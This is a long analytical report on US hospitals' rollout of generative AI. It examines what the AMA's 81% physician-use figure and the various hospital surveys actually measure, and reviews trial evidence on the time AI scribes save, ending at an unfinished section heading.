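# US hospitals' generative AI rollout after the AMA's 2026 finding that 81% of physicians use AI

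## How US hospitals are run, paid and inspected, and where generative AI enters

Generative AI is software that produces new text or other content. US hospitals mostly use it to draft visit notes, replies to patients' messages and letters contesting insurers' refusals to pay, and to suggest billing codes. Hospitals also use predictive AI, which outputs a score or forecast, such as a patient's risk of sepsis. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024.

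In March 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, reported that 81% of the physicians it surveyed use AI professionally. Hospitals themselves have deployed generative AI much less widely. The difference is partly due to what the surveys count, and partly because the people who treat patients in American hospitals are often not the people who buy the software.

### Who decides on AI in a hospital

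The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) counted 6,100 hospitals in fiscal year 2024. Of these, 5,121 were community hospitals, which exclude federal and most psychiatric hospitals. Private nonprofits own 58% of the community hospitals, investors 24%, and state or local governments 18%. Seventy per cent belong to a health system, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals together with clinics and physician groups. A system often chooses software for all its sites, so the same purchase can count once in a survey of health systems and several times in a survey of hospitals.

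The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021) requires a hospital to have a governing body, usually a board, that is legally responsible for its conduct. The board appoints the chief executive, who manages the hospital. The hospital must have an annual budget and a capital plan covering at least three years. A committee of board members, administrators and medical staff prepares both under the board's direction. The board is also responsible for services that contractors provide and must ensure that they are safe and effective. The rule has no provision specific to AI.

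The board also appoints the medical staff, the physicians and other practitioners permitted to treat patients in the hospital. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2015) makes the medical staff, as an organised body, responsible for the quality of medical care. Some of these physicians are salaried hospital employees, while others belong to independent practices and bill for their own work. A further provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) holds the board, the medical staff and the administrators all accountable for the hospital's patient-safety programme, so they share responsibility for the safety of a clinical AI tool.

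In practice, the decision usually starts lower in the organization. The information technology department controls what connects to the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts and through which most hospital AI reaches clinicians. Finance executives have a stake in billing tools because they answer for the revenue. For predictive AI, nearly three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several groups or people were accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four or more, Healthcare Dive reported. Hospitals most often named a dedicated committee or task force (66%), according to *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance*. Such a committee may ask for local validation, a test of the tool on the hospital's own patients and workflow before or during use. Boards seem to have taken up the subject late. The American Hospital Association's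 *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* describes governance of predictive models as only now "emerging as a board-level priority".

None of this governs what a physician does on a phone, where a general chatbot runs in a browser and needs no purchase order or link to the EHR. A physician in an independent practice may also have a tool that the practice bought for its own clinic. The AMA's respondents most commonly used AI to summarise medical research and document care, and summarising research requires nothing from the hospital.

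A December 2025 poll of 518 health professionals, half of them administrators, gives a rough idea of how much AI use is outside hospitals' control. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical software, commissioned the poll. Forty per cent of respondents had come across an AI tool that their organisation had not authorised, nearly 20% had used one, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care. Half of respondents pointed to a need for faster workflows. Only 9% of those who provide care took an active part in writing AI policy, compared with 30% of administrators, which may help explain why clinicians use unauthorised tools.

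The research firm Black Book found that 58% of 136 front-line staff had used a generic tool such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini for work in the previous month, according to *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare* in Becker's Hospital Review. They typically used these tools for patient letters, internal emails and educational material. The 58% figure probably overstates unapproved use, since some hospitals license these products for their staff. Both samples are small, and Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in making its customers worry about tools it did not sell them.

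### One hospital stay, from the note to the payment

Suppose a 78-year-old woman breaks her hip and comes to the emergency department. She has Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. A physician admits her and a clerk checks her coverage. This check starts revenue cycle management (RCM), the series of tasks that ends when the hospital collects its final payment.

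The surgeon examines her, operates the next morning and visits her on the ward. Each encounter needs a written record, which is the first place a generative tool can help. An ambient scribe records the conversation at a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician reviews and signs. Other tools can summarise her old records or draft the discharge summary. The safeguard is human review, the requirement that a person check an AI output before it takes effect. Once signed, the note is the surgeon's own account, and the hospital's bill depends on it.

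Suppose she lost blood during the operation and her haemoglobin fell. The surgeon's note gives the laboratory value and orders a repeat test, but names no diagnosis, and a coder may not infer one from a laboratory value. Clinical documentation improvement (CDI) is the review of charts for conditions that are missing or vaguely worded, so that coders can code them. A CDI specialist sends the surgeon a query asking whether the fall in haemoglobin reflects a diagnosis. The surgeon may reply that it was acute blood loss anaemia, or an expected dip of no clinical importance. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that this anaemia is often recorded as a secondary diagnosis in the obstetric charts that CDI departments review, especially after caesarean delivery. A generative tool can search the chart for such gaps and draft the query. It can also suggest the diagnosis earlier,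 while the note is still a draft.

After discharge, a coder turns the diagnoses and procedures in the chart into standard codes. Software can propose codes for the coder to accept or reject. Gale (2026) reports in *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* that some hospitals are also deploying "autonomous coding" tools, which are meant to do routine coding with little or no human work.

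Medicare then uses the codes to assign each inpatient stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), which sets the payment. MedPAC's *Hospital acute inpatient services payment system* (2025), a guide from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains that the assignment draws on the principal diagnosis, here the broken hip, and up to 24 secondary diagnoses. This step follows fixed rules, so there is nothing for generative AI to write. But certain secondary diagnoses, which can include the anaemia, move a stay into a better-paid group.

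Medicare pays the hospital a set amount per discharge. According to *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)*, a page from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the amount reflects the average resources that similar patients need, regardless of what this patient cost. With few exceptions, Medicare does not pay separately for each item or service, so an extra blood test earns the hospital nothing. An extra diagnosis, however, sometimes raises the payment considerably. The surgeon bills Medicare separately under the physician fee schedule.

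The hospital submits its claim to the payer, which may be Medicare, a commercial insurer or Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes. The payer can pay in full, ask for the records, or refuse to pay all or part of the claim, which is called a denial. Gale describes payers using AI to audit claims and issue denials. If the hospital appeals, a generative tool can pull the supporting passages from the chart and draft the letter. Meanwhile the patient, now at home, asks about her painkillers through the online portal, and a drafting assistant inside the EHR can prepare a reply for a clinician to check.

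Parties to billing disputes tend to confuse coding intensity with upcoding, and the anaemia example shows the difference. Coding intensity is the number and severity of conditions recorded on claims, whether or not patients are sicker. Upcoding is billing for a more severe or costly condition or service than the facts support. The extra code raises coding intensity without being upcoding if the patient had anaemia that the old paper-and-memory process would have missed, but it is upcoding if she had only the expected dip.

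### Regulation, accreditation and certification

Government regulation is the mandatory part of hospital oversight. States license hospitals, and the federal government sets health and safety rules, called the conditions of participation, for any hospital that wants money from Medicare or Medicaid. The duties of boards and medical staffs described above come from these conditions.

A hospital can show that it meets Medicare's conditions by undergoing inspection by a state agency or by obtaining accreditation, which is periodic approval of the whole hospital by a CMS-approved outside organisation. The largest such organisation is the Joint Commission, an independent nonprofit. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025) renewed its approval until July 2030 and requires it to survey each accredited hospital, unannounced, at least every 36 months. The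 U.S. Code's *Effect of accreditation* requires the health secretary to treat a hospital with approved accreditation as meeting the corresponding Medicare conditions. Hospitals call this "deemed status". It lapses if the secretary finds significant deficiencies, and CMS looks for these through its own complaint investigations and random checks.

Accreditation is legally voluntary, since any hospital can choose a state inspection instead, but a lot of money is tied to it. Traditional Medicare and its beneficiaries spent $185 billion on hospital services in 2024, according to MedPAC's *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026). Few hospitals could do without their share. Many states also accept a Joint Commission survey in place of a routine licensing inspection, and some require accreditation for a licence, according to the Joint Commission's *Federal Deemed Status Fact Sheet*.

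Much of what an accreditor checks restates federal law. The Joint Commission's *Hospital Crosswalk* sets its 2026 standards beside Medicare's conditions, and the wording on the board's duties is nearly identical. Accreditors may also require more than Medicare does. When commenters complained to CMS in 2025 that Joint Commission rules on fire drills and door latches went beyond the federal codes, the agency replied that this was allowed. The Joint Commission could presumably add AI requirements to accreditation in the same way, and the National Law Review expected its 2025 guidance on AI to inform future accreditation. Its new AI programme is a certification and does not add AI requirements to accreditation.

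Certification here means an outside body's recognition of one programme or practice within an organisation. Medicare officials also use the word for the government's finding that a hospital meets the conditions of participation. A few Joint Commission certifications help qualify a hospital for payment, including those for lung volume reduction surgery and for one use of implanted heart pumps. The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH) certification is voluntary, and a hospital that never applies keeps its accreditation and its standing with Medicare. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, applicants do not need Joint Commission accreditation, and the programme does not certify individual AI products.

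### The organisations and what each has at stake

The Joint Commission, founded in 1951, evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes. It sets the AI standards and also earns fees for certification, which Healthcare Dive reports vary by an organisation's type and size. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, co-wrote the guidance behind the certification and publishes playbooks on AI governance. When the two announced their partnership, the Joint Commission (2025) said CHAI had 3,000 member organisations, including health systems, patient advocates, technology companies and start-ups. Both buyers and sellers of hospital AI therefore belong to a group that helps write the guidance on its use.

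The AMA wants physicians to have a say in which tools their workplaces adopt, and 85% of its survey respondents wanted to be consulted or directly involved. It also presses the issue of liability, since a physician who signs an AI-drafted note may have to answer for its errors. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that at the certification's launch, the Joint Commission's president, Jonathan Perlin, cited the AMA survey's finding that more than 80% of physicians use AI as a reason for universal standards.

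The two main groups in the billing debate have opposed interests. The American Hospital Association (AHA) represents the hospitals that submit claims, while the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) is a federation of insurers that cover one in three Americans and pay many of those claims. In a press release on its own research, BCBSA estimates that about $2.3 billion in spending may stem from more aggressive coding with AI. The AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such assertions unsubstantiated, attributes the trend largely to older and sicker patients, and accuses some insurers of using automated edits to cut payments without reading the medical record.

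The main events fall within a year. The Joint Commission and CHAI published their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, on 17 September 2025. The AMA survey followed in March 2026 and the certification in June. On 29 July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey system, announced that it was the first to earn the certification, and trade coverage continued into August.

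*U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026), published on the trade site HIT Consultant two days after that announcement, covers most of these topics. It reports the AMA's 81% alongside figures for hospitals, including a Deloitte finding that only 2% of surveyed health systems have deployed generative AI across the whole enterprise. The article compiles existing surveys of physicians, nurses, finance officers and health-system executives, and contains no original research. The surveys differ in who was surveyed and what counted as adoption. The article also praises Keuka College for preparing healthcare workers for AI without giving evidence, which reads as promotion. It is useful for finding the year's surveys, but readers have to consult the original surveys to learn what each percentage measures.

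## What the surveys count as use and as deployment

### The AMA's question and its 81%

For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. It listed 17 uses of AI and asked which ones they "currently incorporate into" their practice. Physicians could also answer that they used none, or that they were uncertain which tools their practice offered. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% named at least one use, 9% were uncertain and 19% reported none.

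The 81% is the sum of the first two groups. One chart accurately labels it "any awareness or use of AI", but the report's summary and the American Medical Association press release describe the whole 81% as users. *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, lists the finding as "awareness or use" but opens with more than four in five physicians "regularly using" AI, although the AMA did not ask how often anyone used AI at work. A physician who is unsure what the practice offers may or may not be using it, so 72% is the better figure for use. It also fits the AMA's definition of explicit use, which is selecting one or more of the named uses.

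The 2023 questionnaire had no "uncertain" option, so that year's 38% includes only physicians who named a use. The comparable figure in the 2026 report is 72%, a little under double. For 2024, the American Medical Association's *AMA Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025) put current users at 66%, but the 2026 report splits that group into 48% who named a use and 18% who were uncertain. Counting only physicians who named a use gives 38%, 48% and 72%, with most of the growth after November 2024. The headline series of 38%, 66% and 81% makes growth look like a surge that is now slowing.

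The corrected series has flaws too. In 2026 the AMA lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 and began including partly completed questionnaires. It warns that such changes limit comparison between years. Physicians may not know when they are using AI, since much of it runs inside other software. In the 2024 wave, 41% had some doubt about whether they used clinical AI tools, and 54% about whether they used administrative ones.

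The AMA drew its 2024 sample from its own database of physicians. The 2026 report gives no sampling frame, response rate or weighting, and describes participation as voluntary. Physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to take part, which would raise the figures. Another 350 participants did not answer the question about use. The share of users would fall from 72% to 57% if none of them used AI, and rise to 78% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely.

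The AMA survey covered physicians in several practice settings, and only 24% of respondents gave a hospital as theirs. Another 38% worked in group practices, some of which belong to hospitals, and 11% worked in solo practice. The AMA also cautions that its adoption figure "does not independently verify organizational deployment".

### What physicians use AI for

Physicians most often used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care (39%, up from 13% in 2024). They also used it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), to document billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%) and to summarise charts (28%). Fewer used it to draft replies to patients' portal messages (19%), to translate (18%) or to help with diagnosis (17%). The list of uses also included predicting patients' health risks, so the AMA's total covers more than generative AI.

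Respondents averaged 2.3 uses, up from 1.1 in 2023. The seven uses above already add up to about 1.8 per respondent, so the 2.3 average almost certainly includes people who reported no use. If so, those who use AI average about three uses.

*More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), an article about the survey for the AMA's news service, mentions OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. The company estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily. That is hard to reconcile with the AMA's finding that 39% use AI for research summaries, counting any supplier and any frequency.

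In the AMA survey, the 88% of physicians who worry about loss of skills include those who are only "mildly" concerned. Seventy per cent were very or somewhat concerned about students and residents, but only 28% were as concerned about their own skills. On adoption, 88% rated it important that a trusted body validates a tool's safety and efficacy and monitors it over time, and 86% wanted their practice or hospital and the EHR vendor to assure data privacy. Physicians tend to say yes to such questions, and majorities rated 19 of the 21 listed factors as important.

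Among physicians, 85% want a say in adoption: 55% want to be consulted and 30% want responsibility for the decision. In 2024, 36% said their practice considered their opinion on technology but gave them no direct influence, and 29% said they had no influence at all.

### Four meanings of adoption

If the surgeon who treated the woman with the broken hip looks up a guideline with a chatbot, a physician is using AI, whether or not her hospital knows. If the hospital signs a contract for an ambient scribe and 20 clinicians try it, the hospital has purchased AI. Once most of the orthopaedic clinics routinely write their notes with the scribe, the hospital is using AI at scale in one area. Enterprise-wide deployment would mean that generative AI is part of ordinary work throughout the organisation, including nursing, billing and administration.

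A survey can find high adoption at the first two levels and very little at the last. Most hospital surveys ask whether the organisation "uses" AI, so a hospital with a small pilot can truthfully answer yes.

### What hospitals report

By that broad test, hospitals are not behind physicians. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 81% used AI of some kind. The most common application was ambient scribes, which 73% of hospitals used. Hospitals also used AI to suggest billing codes from the chart (45%), write portal messages (42%) and write discharge summaries (34%). These figures appeared in October 2026, after most of the commentary on hospitals' slow rollout, and they describe hospitals before the AMA began its survey.

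The researchers used the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital technology. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the previous year's survey. It reported that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI built into their electronic health record (EHR) in 2024 and a further 24.7% planned to within a year. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, which is nearly double the 2024 level but only slightly above the 56% that hospitals' plans implied. Richwine and colleagues instead compare the 2024 figure with 77%, which also includes tools outside the EHR, and describe the rise as more than a doubling that far exceeded those plans.

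Some of the change between years may come from the questionnaire. According to Richwine and colleagues, 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in the EHR in 2024 but only 57% did in 2025. Hospitals are unlikely to have switched off so many working models in a year. The 2025 questionnaire asked separately about AI outside the EHR, and some hospitals may have reported tools there that they had previously counted as part of the EHR. If they did the same for generative AI, the 61% figure is too low. The figures could also be too high, because only about half of hospitals responded each year and those with AI to report may have been more likely to respond. The researchers weighted the answers by size, ownership and other traits, but weighting cannot correct for that bias.

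Hospitals in a health system were 16 percentage points more likely to use generative AI, after adjustment for other characteristics, and those with an EHR from Epic, the largest vendor, were 20 points more likely. Hospitals with high operating margins were also more likely to use it. Critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural and paid by Medicare under separate rules, lagged in predictive AI but showed no significant lag in generative AI. The researchers suggest that this is because AI scribes seem less risky to hospitals than predictive AI and depend less on well-structured data.

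None of this shows how many clinicians at a hospital use the tools. The American Hospital Association (2026) has begun to address this by asking in its latest questionnaire whether certain tools are in "routine use (i.e., not in piloting)". The tools include sepsis alerts, ambient AI for discharge summaries and AI-driven revenue cycle systems. The questionnaire has no such follow-up question for ambient scribes that write visit notes, the most widespread application. It also has a new line for agentic AI, meaning tools that complete tasks on their own, such as scheduling.

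Vendor records avoid some problems of self-report. In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz (2026) used Epic's list of customers for the 12 ambient products in its marketplace and found that 62.6% of hospitals that use Epic had adopted one. But they counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had installed a scribe or was still installing one. They acknowledge that this method doesn't distinguish between a system with a scribe in one clinic and a system with scribes everywhere.

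Their figure also provides little information about hospitals with other EHRs. The adopters they identified make up about 27% of the 6,561 hospitals in their national list, which is a minimum for the country because they did not look for scribes at the rest. After adjustment, adoption was 70% among nonprofit hospitals and 29% among for-profit ones.

### What health-system executives report

Surveys of executives vary even more with the wording. Eliciting Insights, a market research firm, polled executives at 120 US health systems. Garewal reports that 75% "have implemented or plan to implement" at least one AI tool. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 75% are "now using" one, up from 59% in 2025, and so does Asser (2026), in *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems*. The second reading is probably correct,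 since these two sources agree and give a trend in current use. Asser adds that the share using three or more tools rose from 30% to 50%. Clinical note-taking was the most common use, at 68%, and Fierce Healthcare's growth rate implies that it was about 42% a year earlier.

The same firm got quite different results for 2025 in a survey of 233 health systems with the Healthcare Financial Management Association. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* reports that 88% were "using AI internally", and 71% had deployed a pilot or full tool in finance, billing or clinical areas. The firm's figures for roughly the same year therefore range from 59% to 88%. Differences between the samples may explain part of the spread, but "using AI internally" can also include an employee's use of a general chatbot, which would not count as deployment.

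The loosest measure is "adoption activities." All 43 health systems in a survey led by Eric Poon of Duke Health reported them for ambient notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. Only 53% reported a high level of success with AI for clinical documentation.

Deloitte's *2026 global health care outlook* sets the strictest standard. About 30% of the systems it surveyed ran generative AI at scale in select areas, and 2% had deployed it across the entire enterprise. Garewal lists these numbers with US figures, but Deloitte's 180 executives came from large systems in six countries: Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. Deloitte says the 30% applies both in the US and elsewhere. It gives no US figure for the 2%, which is about four executives. It also doesn't define "at scale", so each executive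 decided what it meant.

A separate Deloitte survey of US health plans and health systems had similar results. MedCity News reports that 49% were still experimenting with AI, 18% had not adopted it, and about a third used it at scale. The 30% figure therefore looks reasonable for the US, at least for late 2025. The 2% figure supports only the broad conclusion that enterprise-wide deployment was rare.

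| Source | Who, and when | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | 1,342 physicians, January–February 2026 | Physician names at least one of 17 uses | 72% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2,174 hospitals, April–September 2024 | Hospital uses generative AI built into the EHR | 31.5% |
| Richwine and colleagues | 2,203 hospitals, April–October 2025 | Hospital uses generative AI, inside or outside the EHR | 77% |
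| Yang and Graetz | 2,784 hospitals with Epic, June 2025 | Hospital's system has installed, or is installing, an ambient scribe | 62.6% |
| Eliciting Insights, in Fierce Healthcare | 120 US health systems, 2026 | System uses at least one AI application | 75% |
| Deloitte | 180 executives in six countries, August–September 2025 | Generative AI at scale in select areas | About 30% |
| Deloitte | The same executives | Generative AI across the entire enterprise | 2% |

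### How 81% and 2% can both be true

By Deloitte's proportions, two out of 100 health systems would have deployed generative AI everywhere, 30 would be running it at scale in some areas, and the other 68 would have pilots or nothing.

Suppose that all 200 physicians in the first two systems use AI, and that 80% do in the next 30 systems, which adds 2,400 users. Suppose also that 68% of physicians in the remaining 68 systems use something, perhaps a trial scribe or a chatbot for looking up research, which adds 4,624. The total is 7,224 users among 10,000 physicians, or 72%. If another 900 are unsure what their practice offers, the AMA's method gives 81%, although only 2% of the systems have deployed AI across the enterprise.

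The usage rates in this example are invented, and many real physicians work outside health systems. Most physicians can count as AI users while few systems count as fully deployed, because a physician qualifies after a single use and a system qualifies only when it has AI nearly everywhere. Fewer than 3% of the AI users in the example work in the two fully deployed systems.

Conversely, a health system might give every clinician an AI scribe and call this enterprise-wide deployment even if most of them seldom opened it. To detect this, a survey would have to measure how many eligible clinicians use a tool and for what share of their visits, which none of the surveys in the table does.

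### Tools the hospital has not approved

The AMA did not ask who supplied the tools that physicians named, so its 72% figure combines scribes that hospitals bought with chatbots that physicians found themselves, in unknown proportions. In the same survey, 71% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools that the institution provided or sponsored.

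Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that 17% of respondents in the poll described earlier had used unauthorised tools, the share described as "nearly 20%". Half of the respondents were administrators, so the figure is not an estimate for physicians. Respondents also had to admit to something their employer may forbid, so actual use is probably higher.

In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson and Holmén (2026) analysed free-text answers from a survey of 357 physicians conducted in December 2023 and January 2024. Some physicians used unapproved tools for documentation, patient communication or keeping up with research. Others used them as they would a colleague, to get a second opinion on a rare case or a list of possible diagnoses, for instance. Physicians said the tools made up for gaps in the systems their employers provided, and Petersson and Holmén conclude that prohibition alone is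 a poor response. The legal setting differs from that in the US because European rules require a conformity assessment before clinical use, and general chatbots had not undergone one. The survey also predates most hospital purchases of generative AI, and the study does not measure how common each purpose was.

A recent US survey found a different kind of unapproved AI, in which the organisation itself bypasses its IT department. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations do this at least sometimes. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) puts the figure at 72%. An organisation would answer yes even if only one department had bought a tool on its own, so the 72% does not mean that most hospital AI lacks approval. The survey came from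 Imprivata, which sells software for controlling access to hospital systems and so gains from concern about the problem.

Staff can now also build their own tools with AI. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 healthcare leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without IT's knowledge. A hospital that inventories its AI tools from purchase records would miss these and tend to under-report its AI use in surveys.

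### Whether hospitals were responding to the survey

Garewal writes that institutional adoption "has followed the same curve" as physicians' use, under a title about hospitals racing to adapt. Most of the rollout came before the AMA published its survey on 12 March 2026, so it could not have been a response to the findings. Richwine and colleagues finished collecting their data in October 2025, when 77% of hospitals already reported using generative AI. Epic's customer list dates from June 2025, and Deloitte's survey from August and September 2025. Garewal also cites a study of scribes at five academic medical centres that began in 2023.

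The hospital rollout more plausibly raised the AMA's figure than the other way around. Hospitals installed scribes and drafting tools during 2025, and physicians then reported using them in the AMA's January survey. The share of physicians using AI for chart summaries rose from 12% to 28% between the last two waves, while the share of hospitals with generative AI in the EHR rose from 31.5% to 61%. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Hospital purchases also cannot explain all of the growth, since the largest increase was in research summaries, which physicians can get without their hospital.

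Hospitals may still have used the survey after March to justify a purchase or a policy, but Garewal names none that did. The clearest case of an organisation citing it is the Joint Commission, which did so when it launched its AI certification. Even then, the survey supported work already under way, since the guidance behind the certification came out almost six months before the AMA published its results.

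## AI that writes clinical notes and replies to patients

Ambient scribes are the generative AI tool that US hospitals use most. Like assistants that write replies to patients' messages, they give the clinician a draft to correct, so the time both tools save depends on how long the corrections take.

### From the conversation to the signed note

Most research on AI scribes concerns outpatient visits, such as a follow-up at the surgeon's clinic six weeks after an operation for a broken hip.

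The surgeon asks for permission to record and starts an app on a phone. The Permanente Medical Group, whose physicians treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California, gave patients a one-page handout about its scribe and obtained their consent before using it, according to the AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. Fewer than 10% of patients refused in a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. At the University of Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann (2026) counted 22 refusals, or 0.08%, in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. The most likely error at this stage is omission, because the microphone picks up only speech. The draft will lack the surgeon's examination of the scar unless the surgeon describes it aloud.

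Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text and labels who said what. It can drop a short word, so that "no pain at night" becomes "pain at night". It can also attribute words to the wrong speaker. If a patient's daughter mentions her own sleeping tablets, they may end up on the patient's medication list. Accuracy can vary with a speaker's accent or dialect. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 27 sources, treats bias in speech recognition as one of its six themes.

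A large language model, software that generates text by predicting likely next words, then turns the transcript into a note. It fills in a template with headings such as history, examination, assessment and plan, selecting what belongs under each. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of a patient who mentions chest pain, talks about a grandchild's soccer game, then mentions shortness of breath. The draft should put the two symptoms together, but it may omit one. The model can also invent findings. If the template has a heading for the lungs, the draft may describe them as clear, as most such notes do, even though the surgeon never listened to them.

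The surgeon reads the draft, corrects it and signs. Omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong, so the surgeon has to remember what is missing. The signed note goes into the EHR, where other clinicians may copy an uncorrected error into later notes. The hospital's contract with the vendor determines who keeps the recording and transcript, and for how long. Once they are deleted, nobody can check the note against the conversation.

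Results from the UCLA and Wisconsin trials give only a rough idea of how common errors are, because they don't show what share of notes contain a serious error. UCLA physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" (2.7 or 2.8 on a five-point scale, depending on the product). The usual problems were omissions and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild patient-safety event. At Wisconsin, a language model graded 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 3.97 for drawing information together. Accuracy scores varied more from note to note than the other scores did, so some notes probably scored poorly on accuracy despite the good average.

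### Sixteen minutes in eight hours

In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centres between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 1,809 received access to an AI scribe, and the other 6,772 served as a comparison group. The 1,809 are the "1,800 clinicians" in Garewal's article.

The researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change among clinicians without a scribe from the change among those with one over the same period. Documentation time per eight scheduled patient hours fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours in the scribe group and rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours in the comparison group, a difference of about 13 minutes between the two changes. After adjustment for the individual clinician, the month and the number of visits, the difference was 16.0 minutes (95% confidence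 interval 13.7 to 18.3).

The 16 minutes the scribe saved were 10% of the time these clinicians spent on documentation, but only about 3% of eight hours of scheduled care. For every eight hours of scheduled care, the clinicians also spent about 3.5 hours in the EHR outside scheduled hours, so the saving was about 2.3% of the combined time.

Total time in the EHR fell by 13.4 minutes, less than documentation time did. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other EHR work, such as checking notes for accuracy or answering messages, but the study did not measure this. EHR work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

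Weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 for clinicians with a scribe and from 26.3 to 24.5 for those without one. The gain of 0.49 visits a week attributed to scribes, or about one every two weeks, reflects the smaller decline among clinicians who had one.

These averages include clinicians who had access to a scribe but rarely or never opened it. About 32% used it for at least half of their visits, and they saved 27.3 minutes of documentation and saw one more patient a week. Less frequent users might not gain as much by using it more, since people tend to keep using a tool that suits them. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes, while those in surgical specialties saved 7.0.

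At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and those who opted in may have differed from their colleagues in ways the analysis could not adjust for. Mass General Brigham supplied 5,007 of the 6,772 comparison clinicians, but the main results held when the researchers left it out. The estimates are most reliable for the first five months of use.

### What the randomised trials add

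In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 UCLA physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes, so that volunteers couldn't choose their own group. Over the two-month trial, which began in November 2024, time per note fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group, and by a statistically insignificant 1.7% with DAX. The confidence intervals for the two products overlap considerably, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla is better than DAX.

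UCLA Health reports that physicians with access to the Nabla scribe spent an average of 41 seconds less on each note than before. The control group also spent 18 seconds less, so the net saving was 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over 20 visits. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which lowers the average saving.

At Wisconsin, 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to start using Abridge's AI scribe in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as controls. Consultant360 reports that daily documentation time fell by 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes. When Afshar and Baumann excluded the most extreme 0.5% of observations, the reduction was 0.34 hours and still statistically significant. An apparent reduction in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant when they excluded the top 3%.

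Wisconsin's clinicians may have saved more time than UCLA's because they used the scribe more. The Wisconsin trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe and saw at least 20 patients a week, and their median use was 71% of notes. The time they saved was close to the 27 minutes that frequent users saved in the five-centre study.

Other trial evidence is limited. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging*, a small randomised pilot of DAX, found improvements that were not statistically significant. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, rates the evidence on documentation time as low certainty. Its pooled estimate suggests that AI scribes save time, but the confidence interval runs from a large saving to a moderate increase.

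AI scribes save much more documentation time in simulations than in ordinary practice. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians spent 69.1% less time on documentation with a scribe during simulated visits, but the visits did not become significantly shorter. The clinicians used the scribe for every visit in that arm of the simulation, whereas many clinicians in ordinary practice leave it off most of the time.

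### Permanente's 15,791 hours

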